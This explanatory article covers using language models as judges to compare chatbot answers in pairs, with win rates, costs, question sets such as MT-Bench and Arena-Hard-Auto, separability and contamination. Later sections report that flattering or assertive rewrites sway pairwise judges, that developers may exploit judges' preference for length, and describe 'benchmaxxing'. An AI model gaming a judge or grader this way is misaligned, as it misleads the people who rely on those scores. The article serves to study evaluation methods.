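# Using one language model to judge others: pairwise comparison, prompt templates and limits

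## How one model judges two answers

Pairwise comparison by a language model is a method for ranking AI systems that write text. A program gives two systems the same question, then sends the question and both answers to a third, strong language model, called the judge, and asks which answer is better. The judge's verdict can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Verdicts from a few hundred questions are combined into a ranking. Researchers often call this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and use it mainly for writing, advice, explanation and other work that has no answer key.

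### Why open-ended answers are hard to score

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by matching letters against a key. This method doesn't work for open-ended requests such as writing an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, a task in a well-known question set called MT-Bench. Thousands of different posts would be good answers, and two good posts may not share a sentence.

Older automatic metrics compare an output with a reference answer that someone wrote in advance. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, count the words and word sequences the two texts share. A good post about volcanoes therefore scores badly if the reference is about beaches. Overlap is also a poor guide to meaning, since "the money supply will increase" and "the money supply will decrease" share four words out of five. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with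 MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered both metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. Newer metrics such as BERTScore use a neural network to compare meanings instead of words, but they still need references. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is difficult to collect references diverse enough to cover all the valid answers.

People can compare the answers, but repeated comparisons are expensive. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging answers to 20 questions. That was about $35 an hour, at a little under two minutes per question. A team that wants to compare every new version of its model over hundreds of questions would have to pay raters and wait for them each time. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, put the cost of 1,000 judgments by language models at $6, one fiftieth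 of what the same number of human judgments cost them.

### One comparison from start to finish

The opening example in Zheng and colleagues' paper begins with a multiple-choice question about what happens if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The correct option is that the money supply will increase. The question comes from MMLU, a large exam in academic and professional subjects.

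The two models compared were LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta trained to continue text and little else, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on about 125,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Both answered the first question correctly. They were then asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated its earlier sentence and added a list in which "increasing the money supply" appeared in all three items, twice in the last one. Vicuna-13B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

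Two models with similar exam scores can differ widely in how well they answer conversational questions. On MMLU, where guessing among four options yields 25%, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0% and Vicuna-13B 52.1%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded conversational answers from 1 to 10, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and Vicuna-13B 6.39.

To get a verdict, a program fills in the template, a fixed prompt with empty slots. It copies in both conversations under the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", without the models' names. The fixed text contains instructions for the judge to be impartial, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, write a short comparison, and then give a code letter for A, B or a tie.

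The judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It wrote that LLaMA-13B's answer was incorrect, repetitive and short of clear examples. It described Vicuna-13B's answer as relevant and accurate, and concluded that it was more helpful and detailed. The template's code for that verdict is B, which a few lines of software read and count as one win for Vicuna-13B.

GPT-4 chose the better answer but wrongly praised it as accurate. Vicuna-13B had written that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Bond purchases normally raise bond prices, which lowers yields and tends to make borrowing cheaper. The other answer was so weak that this error did not change the verdict. A verdict records which of two answers the judge preferred, and the preferred answer can still contain errors.

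Such slips may matter less over many questions than this one case suggests. Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better* that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks with known correct answers. But people most need a judge for tasks without known answers, where nobody can run the same check.

### From verdicts to a score

The model under evaluation is the candidate. In many tests its opponent is always the same model, the baseline, whose answers to all the questions are ready in advance. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the candidate wins, usually with ties counted as half:

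win rate = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

If a tie counts as half a win, a candidate with 55 wins, 20 ties and 25 losses over 100 questions has a win rate of 65%. A model compared with itself should score 50%, and swapping the candidate and baseline should turn 65% into 35%. Some tests use a probability instead of a win, tie or loss. In AlpacaEval, as Dubois and colleagues describe it, the judge outputs the probability that the candidate's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities.

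The judge is meant to predict human preference, which is the choice a person would make on seeing the same two answers. That choice depends on correctness only to the extent that the person notices whether an answer is correct. A reader who doesn't know economics might well have missed the mistake about interest rates too.

Agreement measures how well the prediction works. It is the share of comparisons on which two evaluators, human or model, give the same verdict. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another by siding with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so their agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Agreement also depends on whether ties are counted. Two evaluators guessing at random among A, B and a tie agree a third of the time, or half the time if ties are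 left out.

### What stays fixed

All candidates are tested with the same list of questions (the instruction set), baseline, template and judge, so that their win rates can be compared. Each of these also affects the win rate, so a win rate has meaning only relative to the test that produced it.

The choice of instruction set affects the result because models are better at some subjects than others. In Zheng and colleagues' data, Vicuna-13B had an average win rate of 47.5% on humanities questions and 18.0% on mathematics. A test made up mostly of humanities questions would have overstated its overall ability.

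The baseline should be close in ability to the candidates. Scores bunch up near 100% if it is very weak, because every candidate nearly always wins, and near zero if it is very strong. Dubois and colleagues chose Davinci003, an OpenAI model, as the baseline for AlpacaFarm partly because it performed about as well as the models they were training.

The template determines what counts as a better answer. The one in the Federal Reserve example combines accuracy, creativity and the other qualities into a single verdict. A model that gave dangerous advice in a helpful tone could do well under this template. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely neglects safety, but they expect that a changed prompt could cover honesty and harmlessness too.

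Judges differ even when everything else is equal. In one trial from the same study, the judges compared an answer about the central dogma of molecular biology with a copy padded with reworded list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded copy, while GPT-4 preferred the original.

### Chatbot Arena

Most of these tests have used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023, as their standard of comparison. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the first ranking in May 2023, after about a week and 4,700 votes, using the Elo rating system from chess. Vicuna-13B ranked first of nine models. Vicuna's developers had also built the site, so it helped that voters didn't know which models they were judging.

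The votes confirm the gap between exam results and performance in conversation. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists LLaMA-13B and the smaller Vicuna-7B with almost identical MMLU scores, 47.0 and 47.1, but Arena ratings of 826 and 1008. On the Elo scale, that 182-point difference means Vicuna-7B should win about 74% of the votes between the two.

The site was renamed Arena in January 2026 and has more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes (Arena, 2026). Live voting is still too slow and expensive for teams developing a model, so they use automatic tests to predict how people would vote. Dubois and colleagues treat the Arena ranking as only a "silver standard" for these tests, since internet users may reward an answer's surface qualities and miss its factual errors.

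### A short history

The practice took off with LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna*, published on 30 March 2023 by a team from Berkeley and several other universities. It announced a chatbot with "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 helped to write the 80 test questions, then read two chatbots' answers in one prompt and gave each a score out of 10. Vicuna-13B scored 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, but GPT-4 rated its answers equal or better on only 45% of the questions. Vicuna-13B's total also depended on its opponent, rising to 704 when it was paired with the weaker Alpaca-13B. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

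More careful versions followed within weeks. AlpacaFarm, released by Stanford in May 2023, measured win rates against a fixed baseline on 805 instructions. It also replaced human feedback during training with model judgments, so researchers could test training methods cheaply before paying for human data. In June the Vicuna team released MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, along with the first systematic study of how closely GPT-4's judgments match people's. The public MT-Bench table used single-answer grading, in which the judge scores each answer on its own.

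AlpacaEval grew out of the Stanford work and became a public leaderboard with more than 120 models by April 2024. By then its baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge was also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. As the leaderboard grew popular, it became clear that developers could raise their scores by making answers longer, so Dubois and colleagues added a correction for length.

By then, MT-Bench scores could seldom separate the leading models with confidence. In response, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult prompts that an automatic filter picked from 200,000 Chatbot Arena questions. The judge compares each of a candidate's answers with a strong baseline model's answer twice, once in each order, so evaluating a candidate takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

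### Uses in 2026

The models in those early tests are long out of date, but the method is now used on larger pieces of work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, uses it for part of its main index. Its *AA-Briefcase v1.1* consists of 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks, and the models must produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Judges first mark each deliverable against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. They then compare it with another model's deliverable, rather than a single baseline, and decide which has the more thorough and better-supported analysis and which looks more professional. For each comparison the company draws one judge from a panel of three, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to limit favouritism towards any one model family. At the start of December 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with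 a rating of 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 1796, although their confidence intervals overlap.

Two more of the company's tests work in a similar way. GDPval-AA covers 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and in Code2Video-AA the model Gemini 4 Argon judges short product and brand videos that other models have made from written briefs. When software can check the result directly, Artificial Analysis uses it instead of a judge. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, a set of 66 command-line tasks, a candidate passes or fails a suite of automatic tests.

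## When to compare answers in pairs and when to grade them singly

A pairwise verdict records which of two answers is better. Developers often want to know something else, such as whether an answer is correct or a program runs. Other methods check this more directly, and some are also cheaper.

### Five ways to evaluate an answer

Each pairwise comparison takes one call to the judge, or two if the program repeats it with the answers in the opposite order.

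Single-answer grading takes one call per answer, and the score should measure how good the answer is on its own. A team can compare that score with a pass mark, or with last month's score if the judge and template haven't changed.

For questions with a known solution, the judge can compare an answer with that reference and mark it correct or incorrect. This also takes one call, but somebody has to supply the solution first. A reference can keep the judge from accepting mistakes in the answers it grades. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it marked a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Instructing it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often copied errors from the answers in the prompt. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved each problem in a separate call, without the answers,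 and the template included that solution as a reference.

A rubric is a list of separate criteria, often written for one question. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion or how many points it earns, so the output shows which requirements the answer met. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for example, studies judges that award points on exam questions with official point values. Rubrics take work to write and can require many calls to the judge. GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts every task five times and the judge checks one criterion per call, so grading a model takes 6,375 calls, compared with 500 if the judge gave each answer one overall grade.

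A more detailed rubric does not guarantee more reliable grades. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), splitting a rubric into sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement among judges, from 0.577 to 0.556 on a set of summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on health conversations (1 would be perfect agreement). A longer procedure for clarifying the rubric made judges agree more with one another on some of the data, but it did not make them agree more with people.

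Automatic checks need no judge. Software runs the program a model wrote, or inspects the files and records the model left, and reports a pass or a fail. Once somebody has written the tests, each check takes very little work. But the tests cover only what their writer thought of, and code can test few of the qualities that make a memo or a poem good.

### What the comparisons cost

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. With n models there are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 20 models make 190 pairs for every question. Comparing 19 of them only with the twentieth, as a baseline, takes 19 comparisons per question. Judging each pair again with the order of the answers swapped doubles the number of comparisons.

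| Scheme for 20 models | Judge calls per question | With both orders | 500 questions, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against all | 190 | 380 | 190,000 |
| Each against one baseline | 19 | 38 | 19,000 |
| Single-answer grading | 20 | no order to swap | 10,000 |

Arena-Hard-Auto cost about $20 per 1,000 judgments in 2024. At that price, the first scheme would cost $3,800 and the second $380. A single grade should cost less than a comparison because the prompt contains only one answer. Adding a 21st model requires 20 more comparisons per question in the first scheme and one more call per question in each of the others, not counting repeat calls with the answer order swapped.

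Few evaluations compare every possible pair. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing a limited set of pairs, then using the Bradley–Terry model to estimate all the items' scores at once from the results. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) used Elo ratings to rank 232 conference papers from 1,160 comparisons, about 4% of the 26,796 possible pairs.

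### Are pairwise verdicts more reliable?

Many researchers think pairwise comparison is worth the extra cost. *Who can we trust?* (2026) repeats the common claim that pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments. One plausible reason is that a judge may see that one answer is slightly better and still give both an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

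"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" found only a small difference between the two methods. The comparison used the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, with GPT-4's single scores converted into pairwise verdicts. With ties excluded, the methods agreed with each other on 97% of votes, and each agreed with human raters on 85%. With ties included, the methods agreed with each other on only 70%, and pairwise comparison agreed with human raters more often than single grading did, at 66% to 60%. GPT-4 therefore almost never chose opposite winners under the two methods, which differed mainly in how often they produced a tie.

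Ties matter most when someone has to choose the best of several answers to one question. In Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Single scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers, while direct comparison of the same pairs tied on 3.9%. Measured by reference scores supplied with the data, choosing by single scores captured 21.1% of the possible gain over a random choice, and choosing by direct comparison captured 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately bad answer, which raised both percentages.

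Pairwise comparison lost its advantage in a smaller test with four answers per question. Comparing all six pairs captured 68.6% of the possible gain, while scoring each answer singly captured 79.8% and used less than half as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). This is weak evidence for preferring single scores, because the test had only 40 questions and single scores did far better in it than in the large test. A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also did better with single scores than with pairs on 100 questions.

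Finer scores can remove many ties without pairwise comparison. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might give, and a program can use those probabilities to average the scores instead of taking the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy with single scores from 84.0% to 88.0%, still below the 90.5% it reached with pairwise comparison. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller judge, did better with single scores (79.3%) than with both answers in one prompt (76.8% at best). Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers requires a more powerful judge.

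An essay-scoring study by Shibata and Miyamura suggests the opposite for the same small model. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that in that study, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with human scores was 0.633 with pairwise comparison and 0.021 with single scores, where 0 is chance level. But the measure, quadratic weighted kappa, depends on how close the scores are to the human ones, so a judge that ranked every essay correctly but scored them all far too high would do badly on it. Part of the gap may therefore come from where the scores fell on the scale.

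Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and either rate each paper from 1 to 10 or compare papers in pairs. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the reviewers' scores were 0.422 for single ratings and 0.410 for pairwise comparison, a difference well within the margin of error.

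The two methods led to very different decisions to accept or reject papers. When grading papers singly, GPT-4o-mini rated 97% of them between 6 and 8, and the pass mark was 6, so it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. Pairwise comparison rejected 66.4% of those papers, partly because the program had stretched the pairwise ratings to fill the whole scale from 1 to 10.

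Huang and Zhou then gave each method its own pass mark, which rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. On all 11,513 scored submissions, single ratings now agreed slightly better with the reviewers' decisions, with a kappa of 0.112 against 0.079 for comparisons, and used 24% as many calls. Extra calls also helped more when they were used for ratings. On the 232 papers, averaging five ratings per paper, on the same budget as the comparisons, raised the rank correlation to 0.482.

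Pairwise comparison placed the scores better on the scale but did not improve the order of the papers. That improvement would not help in ranking models, where only the order matters. The result comes from one conference and mostly one small judge model. Both methods also did poorly at the task and were right less often than if they had rejected every paper.

Pairwise judges can also be easier to mislead. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and had a model rewrite the answer the judge had ranked lower. The model was told to make it more assertive, elaborate or flattering while keeping the facts the same, including any errors. The rewrite reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of those based on single scores. In a second test, the judges were supposed to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions,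 and both answers in each pair followed all of them. Single scores correctly tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, but pairwise judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7%, although the template allowed ties. All four judges were open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, so the figures may not apply to the strongest judges of 2026.

Coarse scores hid real differences in Landesberg's data, but here they made the judges' grades less sensitive to tone, because a small change in tone seldom changed a score. Pairwise comparison is a good choice when a strong judge has to separate answers that differ in quality by less than one step on the scoring scale. When the answers are equally good, a pairwise judge will often choose by style, so pairwise verdicts are not always more reliable.

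### What a win leaves open

A pairwise comparison picks a winner even when both answers are bad, so a candidate model can beat the baseline on every question without ever meeting the standard a doctor or an employer would set.

A win in a pairwise comparison doesn't show how much better the winning answer is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks and also to score each answer alone. The judges usually named a winner, but their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. When they repeated the same comparison, the judges departed from the majority verdict 13.6% of the time. Some templates also ask for the margin. In Microsoft's *Grader*, a tool for testing AI agents, the judge reports whether one version is "slightly better" or "much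 better", but this still rates the versions against each other rather than against a fixed standard.

Ratings computed from pairwise verdicts have the same limit. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a test of professional work, with 1866 points. The company anchors the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so Claude's rating means that judges tend to prefer its work to that model's. The rating doesn't show how many of the deliverables a client could use, and if every model became worse by the same amount, the ratings would not change.

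Some uses need a mark for each answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies judges that mark students' mathematical solutions against a reference, with partial credit for correct steps. Students could not learn what to correct just from knowing which of them did better. But Huang and Zhou's single ratings were 2.13 points too high on average, so a pass mark needs checking against human decisions before anyone relies on it.

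### What current evaluations use

Most large evaluations in 2026 combine methods. Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1, from nine tests. Four tests, which account for 40% of the weight, use software or a grading server to check results. Two more, which account for 25%, give a judge the correct answers to factual and academic questions. GDP.pdf, which makes up 5%, uses a rubric. FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15%, combines tests with a rubric to grade changes to real software projects. A change that fails any essential check scores zero.

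Only AA-Briefcase, which makes up the remaining 15%, uses pairwise comparison, along with a rubric. The company combines the two by converting the rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches, so the final rating does not show how many requirements a model met. GDPval-AA, which uses only pairwise comparison, was part of the index until version 5.0 and is now a separate test.

Health evaluations have to check whether a response contains specific advice, so HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a task scores zero if the document contains a serious fabrication, even if the document meets every other criterion. This rule doesn't work with a win rate, because a document with a fabrication can still beat a worse one.

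Microsoft's tool uses pairwise comparison more narrowly, to compare an agent's work before and after a change. It runs each comparison in both orders and labels the method "high" in cost. The same test file can also include a simple automatic check, such as whether the agent has created the required file.

| What the team needs to know | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar versions is better | Pairwise comparison in both orders | Two calls per question |
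| How many models rank on open-ended work | Comparison with a baseline, or a limited set of pairs | One or two calls per comparison |
| Whether answers reach a certain level | Single-answer grading | One call per answer, plus human decisions to set the pass mark |
| Whether an answer matches a known solution | Grading against a reference | One call per answer, plus the solutions |
| Which requirements an answer meets | Rubric | Up to one call per criterion, plus writing the criteria |
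| Whether a program or file works | Automatic checks | Writing the tests |

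## Choosing the questions, and what a fixed set leaves out

After choosing pairwise comparison, a team needs a set of questions for the models to answer. Three public sets from 2023 and 2024 show different ways of making one. Researchers wrote MT-Bench by hand, a Stanford team assembled AlpacaEval from existing collections, and an automatic filter selected Arena-Hard-Auto's questions from those asked by real users.

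### Three ways to build a set

Zheng and colleagues based MT-Bench on eight common kinds of request: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. They wrote ten questions for each, 80 in all. Every question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. In one question, the model must calculate f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then find x such that f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model that gets the first turn right has already found the only real solution to the second. In another, the model must write a blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

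AlpacaEval's 805 instructions were chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. Dubois and colleagues could not publish the real questions for privacy reasons, so they combined five public test sets: 252 instructions from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from the original Vicuna test. The instructions include "I'm trying to teach myself to have nicer handwriting. Can you help?" and a question about what would have happened if Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, win rates on the public mixture closely matched win rates on the private demo questions, with an R² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is evidence that the mixture reflects how people used one chatbot in early 2023, but they may use models very differently now.

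Li and colleagues selected Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 prompts with BenchBuilder, a program that looks for demanding questions across many topics. An example of such a question is a request for PyTorch code that counts the faces in every frame of a video and displays the number.

### BenchBuilder step by step

The program started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. An embedding model then turned each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. A clustering algorithm used these lists to group the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

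Next, GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities:

- specificity (the prompt asks for a well-defined output)
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

BenchBuilder dropped every prompt with fewer than 6 points and every topic with an average below 5. More than 500 topics remained. Li and colleagues chose 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each. They illustrate the scoring with these examples, shortened here:

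| Prompt | Points | Topic average | Passes both cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yo, what up my brother" | 0 | 2.7 | No |
| Who was the US president in 1975? | 4 | 3.2 | No |
| Find an accelerating aeroplane's final speed and the force on it | 6 | 5.0 | Yes, barely |
| Count the faces in each frame of a video | 7 | 5.5 | Yes |

Arena's announcement of the set gives the topic cut-off as 6, which would exclude all four.

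Scoring the 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo and would have cost about $45 with the open model Llama-3-70B. The 500 expert-written science questions in the GPQA test cost more than $120,000. On a sample of 200 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the majority vote of three other language models 85.6% of the time. This suggests that models apply the seven criteria in similar ways, but the check used no human labels, so it doesn't show whether people would apply them that way too.

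The cut-off of 6 means a prompt can lack only one of the seven qualities. A request for a short story that needs neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy scores at most 5, so it is excluded however hard it is to write a good story. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects. Because two prompts are taken from each topic, a topic thousands of people ask about counts no more than a rare one.

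### Separability

Li and colleagues wanted a set of questions that could distinguish strong models. They measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance variation in a score. They compared 20 models from 2023 and 2024, or 190 pairs.

| Set | Questions | Separability | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
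| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | 22.6% | 43 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 805 | 83.2% | 158 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 87.4% | 166 |

Harder questions raise separability because on easy ones both answers are good, and the verdict depends on small details or chance. Suppose a candidate beats the baseline on 80% of hard questions but only 50% of easy ones. Its win rate is 65% on a set that is half easy and half hard, and 80% on a set that is all hard. A second candidate exactly as good as the baseline scores 50% on both sets, so the gap between the two candidates doubles from 15 points to 30. With the same number of questions, the confidence intervals would be no wider.

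Li and colleagues found this pattern in three pairs of models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. They drew 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7, and the gap between the two models tended to widen as the score rose.

Difficulty explains only part of MT-Bench's low figure. The set has far fewer questions than the others, and its judge grades single answers from 1 to 10, so the best models' scores bunch near the top. AlpacaEval's instructions are mostly simple, but it has ten times as many as MT-Bench.

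Comparing equal numbers of prompts shows more clearly what the filter adds. Li and colleagues ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 prompts from WildChat, which collects real conversations with ChatGPT, and took two prompts from each of the 125 best topics. These 250 prompts had a separability of 86.7%, compared with 75.6% for 250 WildChat prompts chosen at random. In a similar test with 500 Chatbot Arena prompts, the selected set reached 80.5% and two random sets reached 74.7% and 76.3%. The filter added between 4 and 11 percentage points to separability.

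A set of questions can separate models with statistical confidence and still put them in a doubtful order. The random WildChat prompts separated three quarters of the pairs, but their ranking correlated at only 0.455 with Chatbot Arena's, against 0.915 for the selected prompts. AlpacaEval's developers similarly warn that choosing questions for their statistical power could produce an unnatural set that reliably favours the weaker model. They also warn that researchers might pick the questions that support what they hope to show.

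Choosing questions that separate models well can also make the set less realistic. When AlpacaEval's developers tested 80 instructions from each of their five sources, those from Self-Instruct separated models least well, and the developers suggested that this source could be dropped. But Self-Instruct is the largest source, and removing it would change the mixture that made AlpacaEval resemble the Alpaca demo.

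Closely matched models are hard to rank even with many ordinary questions. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) examined 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that removing two of them could change the top-ranked model. With the second-placed model and all its votes excluded, changing the top-ranked model took the removal of 38 votes. The paper suggests expert raters and curated questions in demanding fields as a possible remedy.

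### What a set weights and what it omits

A win rate is an average over questions, so the mix of questions determines how much each ability counts. Suppose model A wins 70% of coding comparisons and 40% of writing comparisons, while model B wins 50% and 55%. A leads by 55% to 52.5% if the questions are split evenly between coding and writing, but B leads by 53.75% to 47.5% if three quarters of them are about writing.

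MT-Bench weights its eight categories equally, although the gaps between models vary widely by category. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5's average win rate was higher than Vicuna-13B's by 5.8 points in science and technology and by 45.8 points in mathematics.

Two studies found that changing the mix of questions also changes rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) scored models on samples with different mixes. A model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 percentage points across the English samples and 4.95 across the Korean ones. Its distribution of ranks differed significantly in just over half of the comparisons between sampling methods, even though the shape of the leaderboard could stay the same. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, varied substantially by type of prompt, with sharp differences in mathematics and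 data processing. These rankings did not come from pairwise model judges, but a judge's win rate is also an average over questions, so it has the same weakness.

Abilities that a set doesn't test don't count towards a model's score. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto consist of single requests, and MT-Bench stops after two turns, so none of them can show whether a model loses track of a long conversation. Even a second turn can affect ratings, as Zheng and colleagues' human raters favoured Claude and GPT-3.5 more strongly on second turns than on first ones.

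BenchBuilder's filter removes every language except English, so a high score on Arena-Hard-Auto is weak evidence that a model writes Korean or Chinese well. None of the three sets tests a model on editing files or carrying out a project over many steps, which is much of what people now use agents for. AlpacaEval's developers say that its simple instructions probably made the best commercial models of 2023 look closer to open models than they were. They advise against relying on the test to decide whether to release a model, partly because it does not measure the harm a model could do.

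### How a set wears out

As models improve, their scores on a fixed set of questions approach the maximum, which is called saturation. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, leaving later models only about one point of room to score higher. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons with the original baseline, Davinci003. The developers then replaced the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo and also changed the judge, and GPT-4's win rate dropped to 23.6%. A stronger baseline leaves room for better models to score higher, but it doesn't make the questions harder.

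Published questions can also end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. A model may then do well on the test because it has seen the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports conclusive evidence of contamination in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. After seeing a few examples from a test, some models wrote out other questions from it, with the answer options and correct answers.

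Open-ended questions have no answer key to memorise, but a model could still benefit if benchmark material leaked into its training data. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, the Arena-Hard-Auto project offers earlier models' answers and the judge's verdicts for download. A model trained on those files could learn which answers the judge preferred.

Developers can also tailor a model to a test without using its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and gives examples such as generating similar questions, tuning a model to the expected answer format and guessing what the grader rewards. Searching the training data for copied questions would not reveal it. AlpacaEval may have been targeted this way. When Dubois and colleagues corrected its win rates for answer length, the biggest drops in rank were among open models trained on human feedback.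 They considered this consistent with developers exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, though it does not prove that anyone did so deliberately.

### Newer and narrower sets

One response is to keep replacing the questions. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new ones from visitors, but many people type the same thing. In May 2024 its operators removed the excess duplicates, which took out about 8.6% of the votes. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) also encouraged visitors to submit fresh prompts to reduce the risk of contamination.

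BenchBuilder can turn such prompts into a new test at low cost, and in 2024 its developers promised frequent updates. Arena-Hard v2.0 followed in 2025, with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, a kind of work that the original scoring mostly excluded. But win rates on a new set can't be compared with those on the old one, so anyone who wants older models in the new ranking has to run them again.

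Another response is to test one kind of work at a time, as with the legal, health and office tasks described earlier. A law firm learns more from a ranking on legal documents than from one that mixes them with poetry and Python code, but somebody with legal knowledge has to write or check the tasks. *Who Defines "Best"?* instead keeps the broad set and provides an interactive tool that lets users decide which types of prompt matter to them and see how the ranking changes.

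### Questions written by a model

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write new questions. This "examiner" received a category and a sample question, with instructions to write varied, difficult questions that a real user might ask. One question it wrote was how many times longer a cube's sides become when its volume triples. Each pair of candidates answers 40 questions, five in each of eight categories.

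The candidates then debate each question over three rounds, in which they answer, criticise each other's answers and ask follow-up questions meant to expose the opponent's weaknesses. A committee of five models reads the whole debate, discusses it and votes. Memorising an answer to the opening question is therefore not enough to win. But the debate also rewards attacking an opponent, which few users need from an assistant.

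To check for contamination, Zhao and colleagues searched the web for a sample of 100 questions from each test. They found exact matches for 2% of their own questions and 42% of those in MMLU, the academic exam. A looser check for similar sentences flagged 28% of the new questions and 41% of MMLU's. The looser check is more useful for the new questions, because a language model can easily write a question that nobody has published word for word.

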